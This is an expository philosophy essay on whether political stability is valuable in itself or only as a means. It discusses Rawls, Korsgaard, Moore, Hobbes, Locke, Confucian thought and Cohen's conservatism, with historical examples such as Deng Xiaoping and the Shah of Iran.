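# Is political stability valuable in itself, or only for what it secures?

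## What political stability is, and what it means to value it in itself

Political stability is the tendency of a political order to return to its former state after a disturbance. A political order is the settled arrangement of offices, rules and enforcement through which a society is governed. Most people think stability is good, but philosophers disagree about why. Some treat it as a means to peace, or to the security people need before they can plan their lives. Others regard it as one component of a just society, or as worth having only where the society is already just. A conservative strain in political thought values an established order for its own sake. The disagreement matters in practice because governments often cite their stability as a reason to obey them, and the strength of that reason depends on the kind of value stability has.

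On 26 February 1989 Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, told the American president George H. W. Bush in Beijing that China's "overwhelming need is to maintain stability", and that without it even what China had already achieved would be ruined, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1989). The version published in China, Deng's *The Overriding Need Is For Stability* (1989), gives his reasons. Deng argued that reform and opening to the outside world were China's hope, and that neither could continue without a stable political environment. If some people demonstrated today and others tomorrow, he said, there would be a demonstration every day of the year and no time left for the economy. He also predicted that multiparty elections among a billion people would lead to all-out civil war, as in the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political violence that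 Mao Zedong started in 1966. Democracy was still the goal, he said, but rushing would do no good. Six days later, in *China Will Tolerate No Disturbances* (1989), Deng concluded that the government should make no concessions to any force that threatened stability.

"Overriding" describes stability's rank, and a thing can come before everything else and still be worth having only for its results, as air does for a diver. Every reason Deng gave concerns something that stability allows (reform, growth) or prevents (civil war), so his defence does not require stability to be good for its own sake. It does require some factual premises. A "stable political environment" could mean that people are not fighting in the streets or that the Communist Party keeps its monopoly of power. Deng linked the two by predicting that elections would end in chaos, but this premise is weak because his evidence was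 the Cultural Revolution, which happened under one-party rule.

### What may be stable

Anyone who praises stability therefore needs to say what is stable. It could be a particular ruler's hold on power, a type of regime, a constitution, or a set of principles of justice that a society goes on honouring while its laws change. Or they may mean only that there is no civil war.

Any one of these can change while another lasts. An election that removes a president leaves the constitution in place, and where the losers can expect to win next time, the turnover may help the constitution last. The Soviet regime outlived several of its leaders. Spain replaced a dictatorship with a parliamentary constitution in the 1970s without a civil war. The least obvious case is the stability of principles of justice, which the American philosopher John Rawls discusses in *A Theory of Justice* (1999). He holds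 that a conception of justice can be stable through a good deal of institutional change. A society may adopt different arrangements from time to time, provided that it remains just, or nearly so, as it adjusts to new circumstances. A person who cares about this kind of stability may welcome reforms that a defender of the present constitution would resist.

President Jimmy Carter's toast to the Shah of Iran, at a state dinner in Tehran on New Year's Eve 1977, is a well-known example of what happens when speakers don't make clear what is stable. Carter said the Shah's great leadership had made Iran "an island of stability". He also apologised for crediting the Shah that afternoon with twenty-seven years of service to the country instead of thirty-seven, and spoke with some awe of a monument to Iran's 2,500th anniversary (*Toasts of the President and the Shah at a State Dinner*, American Presidency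 Project, 1977). A reign and a nation are different things, and the age of one is no evidence about the other. One week later, as *Jimmy Carter Toasts the Shah* recounts, Iranians began the mass demonstrations that grew into a revolution. The monarchy fell in 1979, but Iran continued as a nation.

### Persistence and stability

Carter's thirty-seven years also show why duration is a poor measure of stability. Rawls took his definition of stability from the general study of systems. To apply it, one identifies the system and separates the forces inside it from those outside, then defines the states the system can be in and the laws that connect them. The system is in equilibrium when it has reached a state that will persist indefinitely so long as no outside force acts on it. That equilibrium is stable if a departure from it produces forces within the system that tend to restore it, unless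 the outside shock is too great. It is unstable if a departure produces forces within the system that carry it further away.

A political order's persistence is weak evidence of its stability unless one also knows what has tested it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl and a marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl will both stay where they are if left alone, but only the first will return to its place after a push. An order may have lasted because little went wrong, or because a foreign ally propped it up each time something did, in which case the restoring force came from outside the system.

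Since every society suffers disturbances, Rawls called a social system practically stable if ordinary disturbances produce forces strong enough to restore its equilibrium within a reasonable time, or to keep it close to equilibrium. He also noted that, strictly, he meant "quasi-stability", in which only some of the system's variables return to their old values. For him these are the justice of the institutions and the citizens' sense of justice, and much else may change. An analyst who uses the definition has to say which variables count. For Deng's China, the answer might be the level of street violence or the party's hold on office, and a reform could easily disturb one without affecting the other.

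Under this definition, the forces that restore an equilibrium can be of any kind, including a secret police or citizens who turn out to defend their courts. Paul Weithman's *Why Political Liberalism?* (2010), a study of Rawls, distinguishes imposed stability, which rests on force or the threat of punishment, from inherent stability, which rests on the allegiance that an order produces in those who live under it. As a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, Weithman sets a high standard for inherent stability, requiring that citizens who already have a sense of justice would, on reflection, rationally choose to keep that sense as part of their character rather than remake themselves so that justice no longer governed their lives. Actual states rely on a mixture, with police enforcing laws that most people would keep anyway. The distinction still bears on value, because someone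 might prize freely given allegiance as an end and think of the police as a regrettable means, even if both restored order equally fast.

### Ends, means and conditions

The phrase "valuable in itself" conflates two ideas. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard separated them in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), the starting point for most later discussion.

One distinction is between instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else, and final value, which it has as an end. For example, people value a bus ticket for the journey, and perhaps the journey for an afternoon with a friend, but they value the afternoon for its own sake.

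Korsgaard's other distinction concerns where the value comes from. A thing has intrinsic value if it is good through its own properties alone, and extrinsic value if its goodness depends on its relations to other things. For example, a family might treasure a grandfather's watch that no longer runs. They value it because it was his, so an exact copy would not have the same worth to them. Yet they do not keep it as a means to anything. A blog post on Korsgaard's paper, *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), treats mementos in general this way, saying that people value the connection to someone they care about in its own right. The watch's value is therefore both final and extrinsic, a combination that people overlook if they assume extrinsic goods must be means.

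Korsgaard equated intrinsic value with unconditional value, which leaves room for things that are valuable as ends but only under some further condition. Her example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which its owner values for its own sake but only if it is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002, revised June 2025) gives an example closer to politics. Good health is good for the person who has it, but if that person is a villain, an observer may deny that his health is morally good and may even think it bad. Someone who gives stability conditional value can likewise hold that a tyranny's durability has no value or is a further evil.

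A thing has constitutive value when it is good as a part of something good, not as a cause of it. The last movement of a symphony, for example, is part of the symphony, not a means to it. One way to tell parts from means is to ask what would be lost by skipping them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a thing is good only because it leads through several steps to some final good, a route that skips some of the steps loses nothing of value. Skipping the last movement, however, leaves the symphony incomplete.

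The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. For example, the consciousness of a beautiful object may be very good, even if the consciousness and the object have little or no value separately. Similarly, stability could be worth almost nothing alone and still make a just society much better. Moore thought that a part's own value stays the same wherever it occurs, and that only its contribution to the whole changes. Jonathan Dancy, a later critic, allows the part's own value to change with its surroundings, even from good to bad. So on Moore's view, stability has the same value in itself under a tyrant as in a just society, while Dancy could say that it is bad under a tyrant.

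### The isolation test

Moore also proposed testing whether something is intrinsically good by imagining it existing entirely by itself and asking whether its existence would be good. He argued in a similar way against hedonism, the doctrine that only pleasure is good as an end. A hedonist would have to prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with very slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty, and Moore found that impossible to believe.

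The test is poorly suited to stability, because stability is always the stability of something. A lifeless solar system whose planets return to their orbits after a small disturbance is stable in Rawls's sense, but it is hard to see what is good about that. A fairer test compares two societies in which all the same things happen and people feel equally safe, except that one would have recovered from a shock that never came and the other would have collapsed. If the resilient society is better, stability has some value beyond its results. People's intuitions about such a case are likely to be weak.

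A more basic objection is that the isolation test can detect only value that a thing has through its own properties. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be good for its own sake. The test would miss this value, because alone in an empty universe the pen would be like any other. Moore could not accept Kagan's suggestion. As Korsgaard explains in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Moore thinks that calling something good as an end attributes the property of intrinsic goodness to it.

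Moore's side has a reply, which goes back to W. D. Ross and which Michael Zimmerman and Miles Tucker have defended more recently. On this view, any final value in the frying pan case belongs to the fact that the pan plays a certain role in someone's life, and that fact has its value because of its own properties. The pan has only extrinsic value, through its connection with the fact. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2000), in *A distinction in value*, hold instead that such states of affairs get whatever value they have from the things involved in them. They suspect that people want to reduce the value of things to the value of states because they mistakenly believe that the only proper responses to value are to prefer it and to promote it.

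The revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves the dispute open. It reports a compromise from Ben Bradley, on which frying pans and pens may have a kind of intrinsic value, though a different kind from that of pleasure or knowledge. The entry keeps the traditional word "intrinsic" for what Korsgaard calls final value, without taking her side or Moore's, so a writer who claims "intrinsic value" for stability may mean either final value or intrinsic value in Moore's sense.

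This matters less for stability than for pens, because stability is already a condition that an order is in. A follower of Korsgaard might say that stability is good as an end when the order is just. A follower of Ross could restate the claim by attributing intrinsic goodness to the fact that a just order is stable. They would disagree about whether stability or the fact has the value, but could still agree about every actual government. The restatement brings conditional value very close to constitutive value, since stability now looks like part of a valuable fact.

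### Five answers

Value as a precondition belongs in a separate category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that lending a house for a year to a struggling artist may be good because of the opportunity it gives him, even if he wastes the year. Stability could be valuable in the same way. It may not bring about justice, but people can hardly begin to build just institutions in the middle of a civil war.

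The title question then has at least five answers. The table names the thinker closest to each, though some of the fits are loose. Edmund Burke defended inherited institutions against the French revolutionaries, but many of his reasons concerned their results. Rawls's place is also uncertain. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Stability*, stress that he consistently held that a theory of justice must meet a requirement of stability, but in *A Theory of Justice* he uses stability chiefly to compare conceptions of justice, and adds that it is not decisive. The others are Immanuel Kant, the twentieth-century British philosopher Bernard Williams, and Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* appeared in 1651, just after the English civil wars.

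| Kind of value | What it means for stability | Closest thinker |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional final value | Good as an end in any order, just or unjust | Burke, with reservations |
| Conditional final value | Good as an end, but only where the order is just | Rawls |
| Constitutive value | Good as a part of justice | Kant |
| Value as a precondition | Good because justice cannot begin without it | Williams |
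| Instrumental value | Good so far as it brings peace and security | Hobbes |

Several of these can be true together. Health is worth having for its own sake and also for the work it allows, and stability might be part of justice as well as a means to prosperity. That makes "only for what it secures" the harder thesis to establish, since its defenders have to show that stability has no value apart from its results.

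## Hobbes: stability for the sake of peace

Thomas Hobbes defended obedience to government as a means to peace, though he has a reputation for prizing order above everything. In *Leviathan*, which appeared two years after the execution of Charles I, he told subjects never to rebel or dispute their ruler's power. He based that conclusion on claims about what happens to people who have no effective government.

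### From equality to war

Chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery*, starts from the premise that people are roughly equal. The weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. So nobody is strong enough to be safe, and everyone has some hope of getting what he wants. If two people want the same thing and cannot share it, they become enemies.

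Someone who plants a field or builds a good house can expect others to come in force and take it, perhaps along with his life. Whoever takes it then faces the same danger from the next invader. Hobbes argues that the most reasonable defence is "anticipation", subduing other people before they attack. Even people who would be content with modest holdings have to do this, because some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, and those who only defend themselves cannot survive for long. People also fight for their reputation, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

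Hobbes defines war as the known disposition to fight, for as long as there is no assurance to the contrary, and he calls all other time peace. He compares war to bad weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. By this definition, a ceasefire in which each side expects the other to attack is still war. Some durability is therefore part of what Hobbes means by peace, so stability is not merely a means to it. But he is explicit about why war is bad. Nobody works, because nobody can count on keeping the results, so there is no farming, shipping, building or learning. Worst of all, people live in continual fear of violent death.

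Hobbes did not believe that the whole world had ever lived like this. His main evidence was civil war, which showed how people behave once they lose a peaceful government. He also asked readers why they lock their doors at night, and even lock their chests against their own children and servants, when laws and officers protect them.

Scholars still disagree about what drives the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out several readings. People may be too shortsighted to pursue their own long-term interest. They may be fully rational but caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by attacking although all would do better if nobody did. Or a proud and spiteful minority may force everyone else to arm. If the prisoner's dilemma is the right model, even sensible people need an enforcer, whereas education might correct shortsightedness.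 The entry also notes that families and clans would soften Hobbes's picture of isolated individuals, but that the same causes could set small groups against each other.

### Why the power must be undivided

Hobbes argues in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* (Jonathan Bennett's modernised text, 2007) that promises alone will not end such a war, because covenants without a sword behind them are only words. A small band cannot provide security either, because a slightly larger enemy will defeat it, and an alliance made for a single war falls apart once the common enemy has gone. Each person must therefore covenant with every other to give up the right to govern himself to a sovereign, either one man or one assembly, and to authorise everything the sovereign does.

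Hobbes holds that the sovereign makes no covenant with the subjects and so cannot break one. He gives a practical reason in chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*. Suppose a king had accepted the crown on certain conditions, and some subjects later accused him of breaking those conditions while others denied it. No judge could settle the dispute, so the two sides would have to fight, and everyone would again have to protect himself by his own strength.

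Hobbes argues against dividing the sovereign's powers on similar grounds. Courts are useless without soldiers to enforce their judgments, and soldiers without money to pay them, so whoever holds one of these powers can paralyse the rest. He blamed the English civil war on the widespread opinion that King, Lords and Commons shared the powers of government. Without that opinion, he thought, the people would never have split into opposing armies.

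In chapter 29, Hobbes describes what weakens or dissolves a commonwealth. A man who wants a kingdom sometimes settles for less power than peace requires. When he has to take back the rest in an emergency, it looks like an injustice, and people rebel with help from foreign rulers, as the barons did against King John with help from the French. Hobbes attributes the Roman republic's civil wars to the fact that neither the senate nor the people claimed the whole power. He also argues that the sovereign cannot be subject to his own laws, because this would require a judge with power to punish him. That judge would be the real sovereign and would need another judge above him, and so on without end. Hobbes compares a monarchy that divides taxation, military command and lawmaking among three bodies to a man he had once seen with another man growing out of his side, though he thought the comparison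 would be exact only if a third had grown out of the other side.

The regress of judges shows that someone must have the last word in each dispute, but not, as Hobbes wanted to prove, that the same body must have the last word in all of them. A court could have the final say on elections and a legislature on taxes. Hobbes would reply that the two will eventually quarrel over which of them has the authority to decide a question. Such quarrels do happen, but most end without bloodshed. The United States has divided its powers since 1789 and has fought one civil war in that time. Hobbes could cite that war in his favour, although the constitution survived it.

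His next premise is that every form of government has its inconveniences, but the worst that any can do to the people in general is "scarce sensible" beside the miseries of civil war. He says in chapter 18 that people fail to see this because their passions and self-love work like magnifying glasses, making every small payment look like a great grievance. They lack moral and civil science, the telescope that would show them the distant disasters those payments prevent.

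The duty not to resist follows only if civil war is far worse than bad government. Suppose living under a certain ruler is one-hundredth as bad as a civil war. Then rebellion is a mistake if it carries more than a one-in-a-hundred chance of starting one, even if it would otherwise succeed completely. If the ruler is half as bad as a civil war, rebels could accept almost an even chance. Hobbes avoids this calculation by treating the harm that governments do as negligible and the danger of disobedience as nearly certain. In chapter 30, *Of the Office of the Soveraign Representative*, he compares disobedient reformers to the daughters of Peleus in the Greek myth, who cut up and boiled their aged father in the hope of making him young again.

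### What obedience is for

Chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, opens by saying that people accept restraint for the sake of their own preservation and a more contented life, which Hobbes calls their "finall Cause, End, or Designe". Chapter 30 applies the same standard to the ruler, whose office is to procure the safety of the people. Safety here includes both "a bare Preservation" and all the other contentments of life that people can acquire by lawful work without endangering the commonwealth. The sovereign should therefore give rich and poor equal justice and provide for those who cannot work. A law that the people do not need is not a good law, even if it benefits the ruler. A sovereign who kept perfect order among destitute subjects would be failing in his office, although he would answer for it only to God.

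Hobbes also explicitly calls the sovereign's powers means. He says a ruler who gives any of them away does wrong, because "he that deserteth the Means, deserteth the Ends". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his more general statement that "peace is good, and therefore also the way or means of peace are good". On this principle, whatever holds a government together is good as a means to peace.

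Hobbes's account of failed governments is the best evidence that he values stability for the sake of peace. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Liberty of Subjects", he writes that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them, because "The end of Obedience is Protection". A prisoner of war may accept an enemy's offer of life and liberty in return for submission, and he then owes obedience to his captor. Hobbes grants that a defeated monarch keeps his right to rule, but holds that people who have lost the monarch's protection no longer have to obey him.

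In *A Review, and Conclusion*, which closes *Leviathan*, Hobbes specifies when people may submit to a conqueror. Ordinary subjects may do so once the conqueror's guards and garrisons control their means of life. A soldier must wait until his own side has no army in the field or can no longer supply him. These conditions applied to English royalists in 1651, who had to decide whether to submit to the republic that had killed their king. Hobbes also advises conquerors not to demand approval of how they came to power, since there is "scarce a Common-wealth in the world" whose beginnings anyone could justify in conscience.

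Hobbes gives subjects no reason to stay loyal to an established order after its defeat, or even to regret its passing, as someone who valued that order as an end would have. He is also relaxed about disorder that leaves ordinary life intact. Kings have no common power over them and face each other like gladiators, with weapons pointed and spies at work, which is war by his definition. But because this protects their subjects' industry, he says it does not lead to the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

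Hobbes appeals to what order secures even in passages that sound like reverence for order. He writes that commonwealths are designed to last as long as mankind, and that a people should not want to change its form of government even when its neighbours prosper under another. His reason is that prosperity comes from obedience and concord, not from any particular form of government, so a people who disobey in order to copy their neighbours will lose what they hoped to gain. He adds a law of nature that everyone must, as far as he can, protect in war the authority that protects him in peace. His argument is that a person who claims a right to preserve himself cannot consistently claim a right to destroy the one who preserves him.

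Hobbes's rule against disobedience can be strict even if it is justified entirely by the peace it secures. He forbids people to disobey even when they think disobedience would serve peace better, because he distrusts their private judgment about when it would. Similarly, people who agree that they need a referee may also agree not to overrule him each time they think him mistaken, because if they did, they would soon have no referee.

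Hobbes values stability as a means. Durability is part of peace, because peace requires assurance, but he values peace itself for the life and contentment it makes possible. For him, the value of stability depends on whether the political order protects its subjects, not on whether it is just. He thinks no law can be unjust, because the subjects have authorised whatever the sovereign does.

### Locke's polecats and lions

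John Locke rejected Hobbes's bargain in his *Second Treatise of Government*, published in 1689. In section 93, he wrote that anyone who recommends absolute monarchy as a refuge from the state of nature must think people foolish enough to guard against polecats and foxes but feel safe being devoured by lions. He thought an absolute ruler, who commands an army and is restrained by no law, was more dangerous than the neighbours of about equal strength whom a person would face without a government.

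Hobbes had a partial answer to this in chapter 18. Rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, he argues, because a ruler's strength consists in theirs. He blames heavy taxes on subjects' unwillingness to contribute to their own defence. This argument is plausible for a king who lives off his people's work and fears his neighbours. It is much less plausible for a ruler who lives off oil or foreign aid, and it gives no reassurance to a minority whose land everyone else wants. Hobbes compares civil war with the harm that a government does to "the people in generall", but a group that its government has set out to destroy might prefer its chances in a civil war. Chapter 21 makes the group's position worse, because it allows each member to defend their own life but gives nobody the liberty to resist the sovereign in defence of another person, "guilty, or innocent".

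Hobbes's better reply to Locke is that someone must decide when a ruler has become a danger to his subjects. If each subject decides for himself, they will disagree, and the disagreement may end in the war that they set up a government to avoid. Locke accepted that the people would have to judge, and thought this safe because they put up with a great deal before they rebel. The dispute is then largely about facts, such as how often limits on government lead to civil war and how many people absolute rulers kill. Locke cares about liberty and property as well as life, but he too judges a government by what it secures for the people under it. If Locke is right, Hobbes has chosen a poor means to safety, but stability is still valuable as a means.

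### The right that subjects keep

Hobbes held that nobody can give up the right to defend his own body. A man justly condemned by the sovereign may still resist his executioners. Subjects may refuse orders to kill or wound themselves, or to go without food or medicine, and they need not confess to a crime without an assurance of pardon.

The American philosopher Jean Hampton argued in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) that this concession ruins the case for absolute sovereignty. If subjects keep the right to preserve themselves, each must judge when obedience endangers him. The sovereign's power then depends on his subjects judging that obedience serves their preservation, which brings back the private judgment that caused the war. Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary of Hobbes, had already raised this worry, calling *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism", according to the Stanford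 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which leaves open whether the charge succeeds.

Chapter 21 contains limits that Hampton's critics can use. Subjects have no liberty to refuse an order if refusing would frustrate the purpose for which they set up the sovereign. When the defence of the commonwealth needs everyone who can bear arms, they must all fight. A condemned man struggling with his guards is hardly a threat to the state, and since he may not call on his neighbours for help, his right to resist is unlikely to lead to rebellion.

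The right to resist in self-defence can extend to whole groups. Hobbes says that when a great many men have already resisted the sovereign unjustly and all expect to die for it, they certainly have the liberty to join together and defend one another. The original rebellion was unjust, but taking up arms afterwards to save their lives is not. Only an offer of pardon removes the plea of self-defence, so a sovereign who threatens every rebel with death gives them all a right to keep fighting. The rule that obligation ends when protection does creates a wider exception to the duty to obey, because each subject has to judge for himself whether he is still protected.

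Hampton's objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that the sovereign's authority is absolute, although a cautious ruler could limit the problem by offering pardons. It also supports the view that Hobbes valued order as a means. Hobbes could have avoided the objection by requiring subjects to die without resisting when the sovereign commanded it, but he refused because people had accepted a sovereign in order to stay alive.

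### Who is to force the army?

Hobbes himself raised another difficulty in *Behemoth*, his dialogue on the English civil war, which appeared in 1679. If people do not know their duty, an army might force them to obey the laws, "but what shall force the army?" He mentions the janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's own troops, who had killed Sultan Osman.

It is hard to read Hobbes as relying on fear alone. A sovereign can frighten his subjects with soldiers, and those soldiers with other soldiers, but at some point he needs people who obey without being threatened. Chapter 29 of *Leviathan* describes how Julius Caesar won his army's affection and used it to master both the senate and the people of Rome. In Weithman's terms, imposed stability requires at least a little inherent stability among the enforcers.

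In chapter 30 of Leviathan, Hobbes argues that punishment cannot secure the sovereign's essential rights, because rebels regard it as an act of hostility and fight back as soon as they think they are strong enough. The sovereign must therefore have the people taught why they should obey him. Hobbes wanted regular days set aside for this instruction, modelled on the Jewish Sabbath. He also wanted correct teaching in the universities, because they trained the preachers from whom most people learned their duties. He thought that ordinary people's minds were like clean paper and would take whatever public authority printed on them. The English Civil War is poor evidence for this view, since many ordinary people had listened to preachers who opposed the king.

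An army may also hold together even if its soldiers believe in nothing, because each expects the others to obey and to punish him if he refuses. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, but other commanders carried out their orders and the government survived. Such obedience can collapse quickly once the expectation changes. In Romania that December the army went over to the protesters, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day.

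Hobbes treats the allegiance that public teaching would produce as a means to security, not as good for its own sake. He describes this teaching as the sovereign's duty and also his "Benefit", because it protects him against rebellion. The sovereign needs allegiance for the same reason that he needs an army, and Hobbes thought allegiance more reliable.

### Two sayings that sound absolute

Defenders of order often quote the medieval jurist Ibn Taymiyya as saying that sixty years of an unjust ruler are better than one night without a ruler. In his treatise on government according to religious law, *al-Siyasa al-shar'iyya*, he introduces the line as an existing saying, with the words "it is said", and adds that experience shows it to be true. In the surrounding passage he argues that people cannot meet their needs without living together, that those who live together need someone in charge,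 and that nobody can enforce right and forbid wrong without power. He also notes that the Prophet told even three travellers to appoint a leader.

This is an argument about means, though the ends include religion as well as safety. Ibn Taymiyya did not accept every ruler. He urged Muslims to fight the Mongol rulers of Iran who invaded Syria, even though they had converted to Islam, because they did not govern by its law. The saying also compares an unjust ruler with no ruler at all, not with a just one, so it counts against a reformer only if reform would bring down the whole government.

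Deng's remark to Bush usually circulates as the slogan "stability overrides everything", which reverses the word order of the Chinese title under which his talk appeared. Deng assumed that trying to change the form of government would destroy it, as Hobbes did when he used the story of the daughters of Peleus. The slogan leaves out that assumption and the reasons that made Deng's claim instrumental, so an official can use it against a demonstration that endangers neither the economy nor the peace.

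## Order valued for its own sake, and the problem of the stable tyranny

Hobbes gave reasons for wanting order, so anyone who rejects those reasons can reject his conclusion. Someone who values order as an end is harder to argue with, because she thinks it worth having even where it secures nothing further. She also has to accept that a tyranny that recovers from every revolt has at least something in its favour. Few philosophers have themselves defended the view that order is valuable as an end. A recent reading of the early Confucians comes closest, and G. A. Cohen, a Marxist, held a related but more cautious view.

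### Order in the early Confucian texts

Most modern scholars think that the early Confucians justified political authority by appeal to an ethical ideal. The political theorist Loubna El Amine challenged this view in *Classical Confucian Political Thought* (2015), which focuses on the *Analects*, a collection of sayings attributed to Confucius, and on the *Mencius* and the *Xunzi*, named after two of his later followers. She concludes that for these thinkers "political order is an end in itself, not a means toward virtue" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Thought in Chinese Philosophy*).

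One of her reasons is that the Confucians accepted hereditary kings. Mencius says that the throne once passed from sage to sage, from Yao to Shun to Yu, and afterwards from father to son. He defends the change, adding that Heaven deposes a hereditary ruler only if he is as bad as the worst tyrants of the past. A thinker who wanted government chiefly to spread virtue would have reason to keep looking for sages, since heredity produces many mediocre kings, though it does make the succession predictable.

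El Amine also relies on the Confucians' attitude to the hegemons, feudal lords who kept a rough peace among the Chinese states after the Zhou kings lost their power. Confucius thought that Guan Zhong, chief minister to the first hegemon, did not understand ritual, yet he praised him for bringing the lords together without war. Xunzi placed the hegemon, whose allies can trust his word, below the true king but above rulers who live by scheming. El Amine adds that these thinkers asked common people only for orderly habits and valued ritual because it regulates how people behave, even if it does not change their characters.

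Eric Hutton, a translator of the *Xunzi*, replies that El Amine counts only the highest Confucian virtues, such as humaneness and wisdom. If respect for one's parents is also a virtue, a government that teaches it to farmers is giving them a moral education. In *A Reply to Professor El Amine*, David Elstein (2017) considers the same question one of the main points on which he and El Amine still disagree.

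Hutton also cites passages that El Amine does not discuss. Confucius predicts in the *Analects* that a true king would bring about a return to humaneness within a generation, and many Chinese commentators think he means humaneness among the common people. This is good evidence that he hoped for more than order. In the *Xunzi*, Heaven sets up the ruler for the sake of the people, though many scholars doubt that Xunzi wrote that chapter. Even if he did, El Amine could answer that order is what the people need from a ruler. Xunzi also says that a petty man can hold a single state but only a sage can hold the empire. This counts against her claim that order doesn't strictly require sages, but it is compatible with her main thesis, since it makes virtue a means to order.

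Leong Chan (2021), in *Virtue-Based Politics*, asks what makes order so valuable and objects that calling it an end in itself begs the question. He thinks the Confucians valued order because stability promotes people's welfare. Chan's demand for a further reason cannot settle the matter, because reasons have to stop somewhere and El Amine may think they stop at order. But Confucius's praise of the minister Guan Zhong supports Chan, since Confucius adds that people still benefit from what Guan Zhong did.

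Another passage in the *Analects* is harder for Chan to explain. Confucius says a government needs food, weapons and the people's confidence. Asked what he would give up if he had to, he names weapons first and then food, because everyone dies sooner or later but a state without its people's confidence cannot stand. Chan could reply that a government nobody trusts will not feed anyone for long.

Chan proposes that order, welfare and virtue support and even partly constitute one another, so scholars should stop asking which is the means and which the end. But it is still useful to ask what order would be worth without welfare and virtue, and a stable tyranny comes close to being such a case.

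El Amine's answer to Chan suggests that she would not defend the tyranny either. She says that Confucian order depends on interests that rulers and subjects share, and that it aims at social harmony, which can be virtuous as a whole even if some of its parts are not. A regime whose hungry and frightened subjects failed in every revolt would be stable without having this kind of order. Mencius did not condemn the overthrow of such regimes. When a king asked him whether a minister could rightly kill his sovereign, he replied that he had heard of the punishment of the outcast Zhou, the last Shang king, but not of the murder of a ruler.

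### Cohen's defence of existing value

El Amine's thesis concerns what the Confucians believed. The best source for an argument that people are right to conserve things for their own sake is *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011). Cohen, who had spent his career defending socialism, argues for "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value" even when something better could replace it.

Cohen's argument has three premises. The first is that a thing with intrinsic value, by which he means value apart from its consequences, deserves to be cherished. The second is that nobody cherishes a thing unless they see a reason to regret its destruction as such. Someone who would happily exchange a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso does not cherish the Tintoretto, but treats it as a container for beauty. The third is that people who care only about the amount of value in the world never have this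 reason for regret. If the painting is destroyed, they can regret that nothing as good replaced it, but if something did, they have nothing to regret. Cohen concludes that caring only about the amount of value is a mistake, and that people are right to favour existing valuable things over somewhat better replacements.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, calls the resulting principle existential conservatism. If an existing thing has value other than as a means, there is reason to preserve it because it already exists, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it.

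Nebel doubts that the argument establishes this. He agrees that people should care about valuable things and not merely about the value in them, but denies that it follows that they should refuse to exchange one for another. Suppose someone treasures a dress because Princess Diana wore it, and loses it in acquiring another that she wore. They might be content with the exchange even if they never saw the first dress as a mere container for value. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives the example of a painter who loves making particular pictures but has little interest in keeping old ones.

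Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, offers another explanation for many of Cohen's examples. A thing's history can add to its final value, so a replacement that seems better may not be, because it lacks that history. Someone who only wanted to maximize value would then often keep the old thing too. This could explain why people hesitate to replace a two-hundred-year-old constitution with one that seems slightly better.

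Cohen's bias has limits. According to Bader's formula in *Finding Oneself in the Other* (2013), y should replace an existing thing x only if y − x is greater than Δ(x), the extra weight x has because it exists. If a constitution is worth 100 and its existence adds 10, reformers should replace it only with something worth more than 110.

Bader shows that a bias in favor of existing constitutions can count against adopting an inferior one and then, once it has been adopted, in favor of keeping it. Suppose that one proposed constitution is worth 108 and another 114. Reformers should adopt the second, but they adopt the first by mistake. Its existence now adds, say, 10 to its weight, so only something worth more than 118 may replace it, and the better proposal no longer qualifies.

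Scheffler bases the reason to preserve a thing on people's attitudes. He thinks that valuing something partly means seeing oneself as having reason to preserve it, and that this reason is real when the thing deserves to be valued. Nebel objects that people also have reason to save a great work of art or a distant ecosystem that nobody yet values. He proposes instead that some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and that people have reason to preserve such a thing when, and because, lasting longer would be good for it.

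The three versions apply differently to a political order. For Cohen, the question is whether the order has any value as an end. For Scheffler, it is also whether the people concerned value it, so two citizens of the same country may have different reasons. Nebel would ask whether an order, as distinct from the people who live under it, is the kind of thing worth caring about for its own sake. He doesn't settle which things are, but he excludes some political bodies, such as the Nazi Party. He says events can go well or badly for the party, but nobody has reason to want them to go well.

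### Is it the order or its stability that matters?

Even if Cohen is right, his argument supports preserving a valuable order, and the value of that order's stability is a separate matter. A museum controls the humidity of its galleries to preserve the paintings, not because anyone values the humidity itself. An order's ability to recover from shocks could matter in the same way, as a means of preserving something that people value as an end.

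What Cohen defends also differs from stability, which involves a return to a former state. Nebel points out that existential conservatism gives no reason to go back. He imagines that All Souls, the Oxford college that Cohen loved, starts admitting undergraduates, hosts children's parties and turns into a Christian rock label. If the changed college still has some value as an end, Cohen's principle favours keeping it as it now is. Similarly, if a coup replaces a good constitution with another that has some merit, the principle protects the new constitution from the day it takes effect. According to Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024), Cohen accepted this result but thought it a shortcoming.

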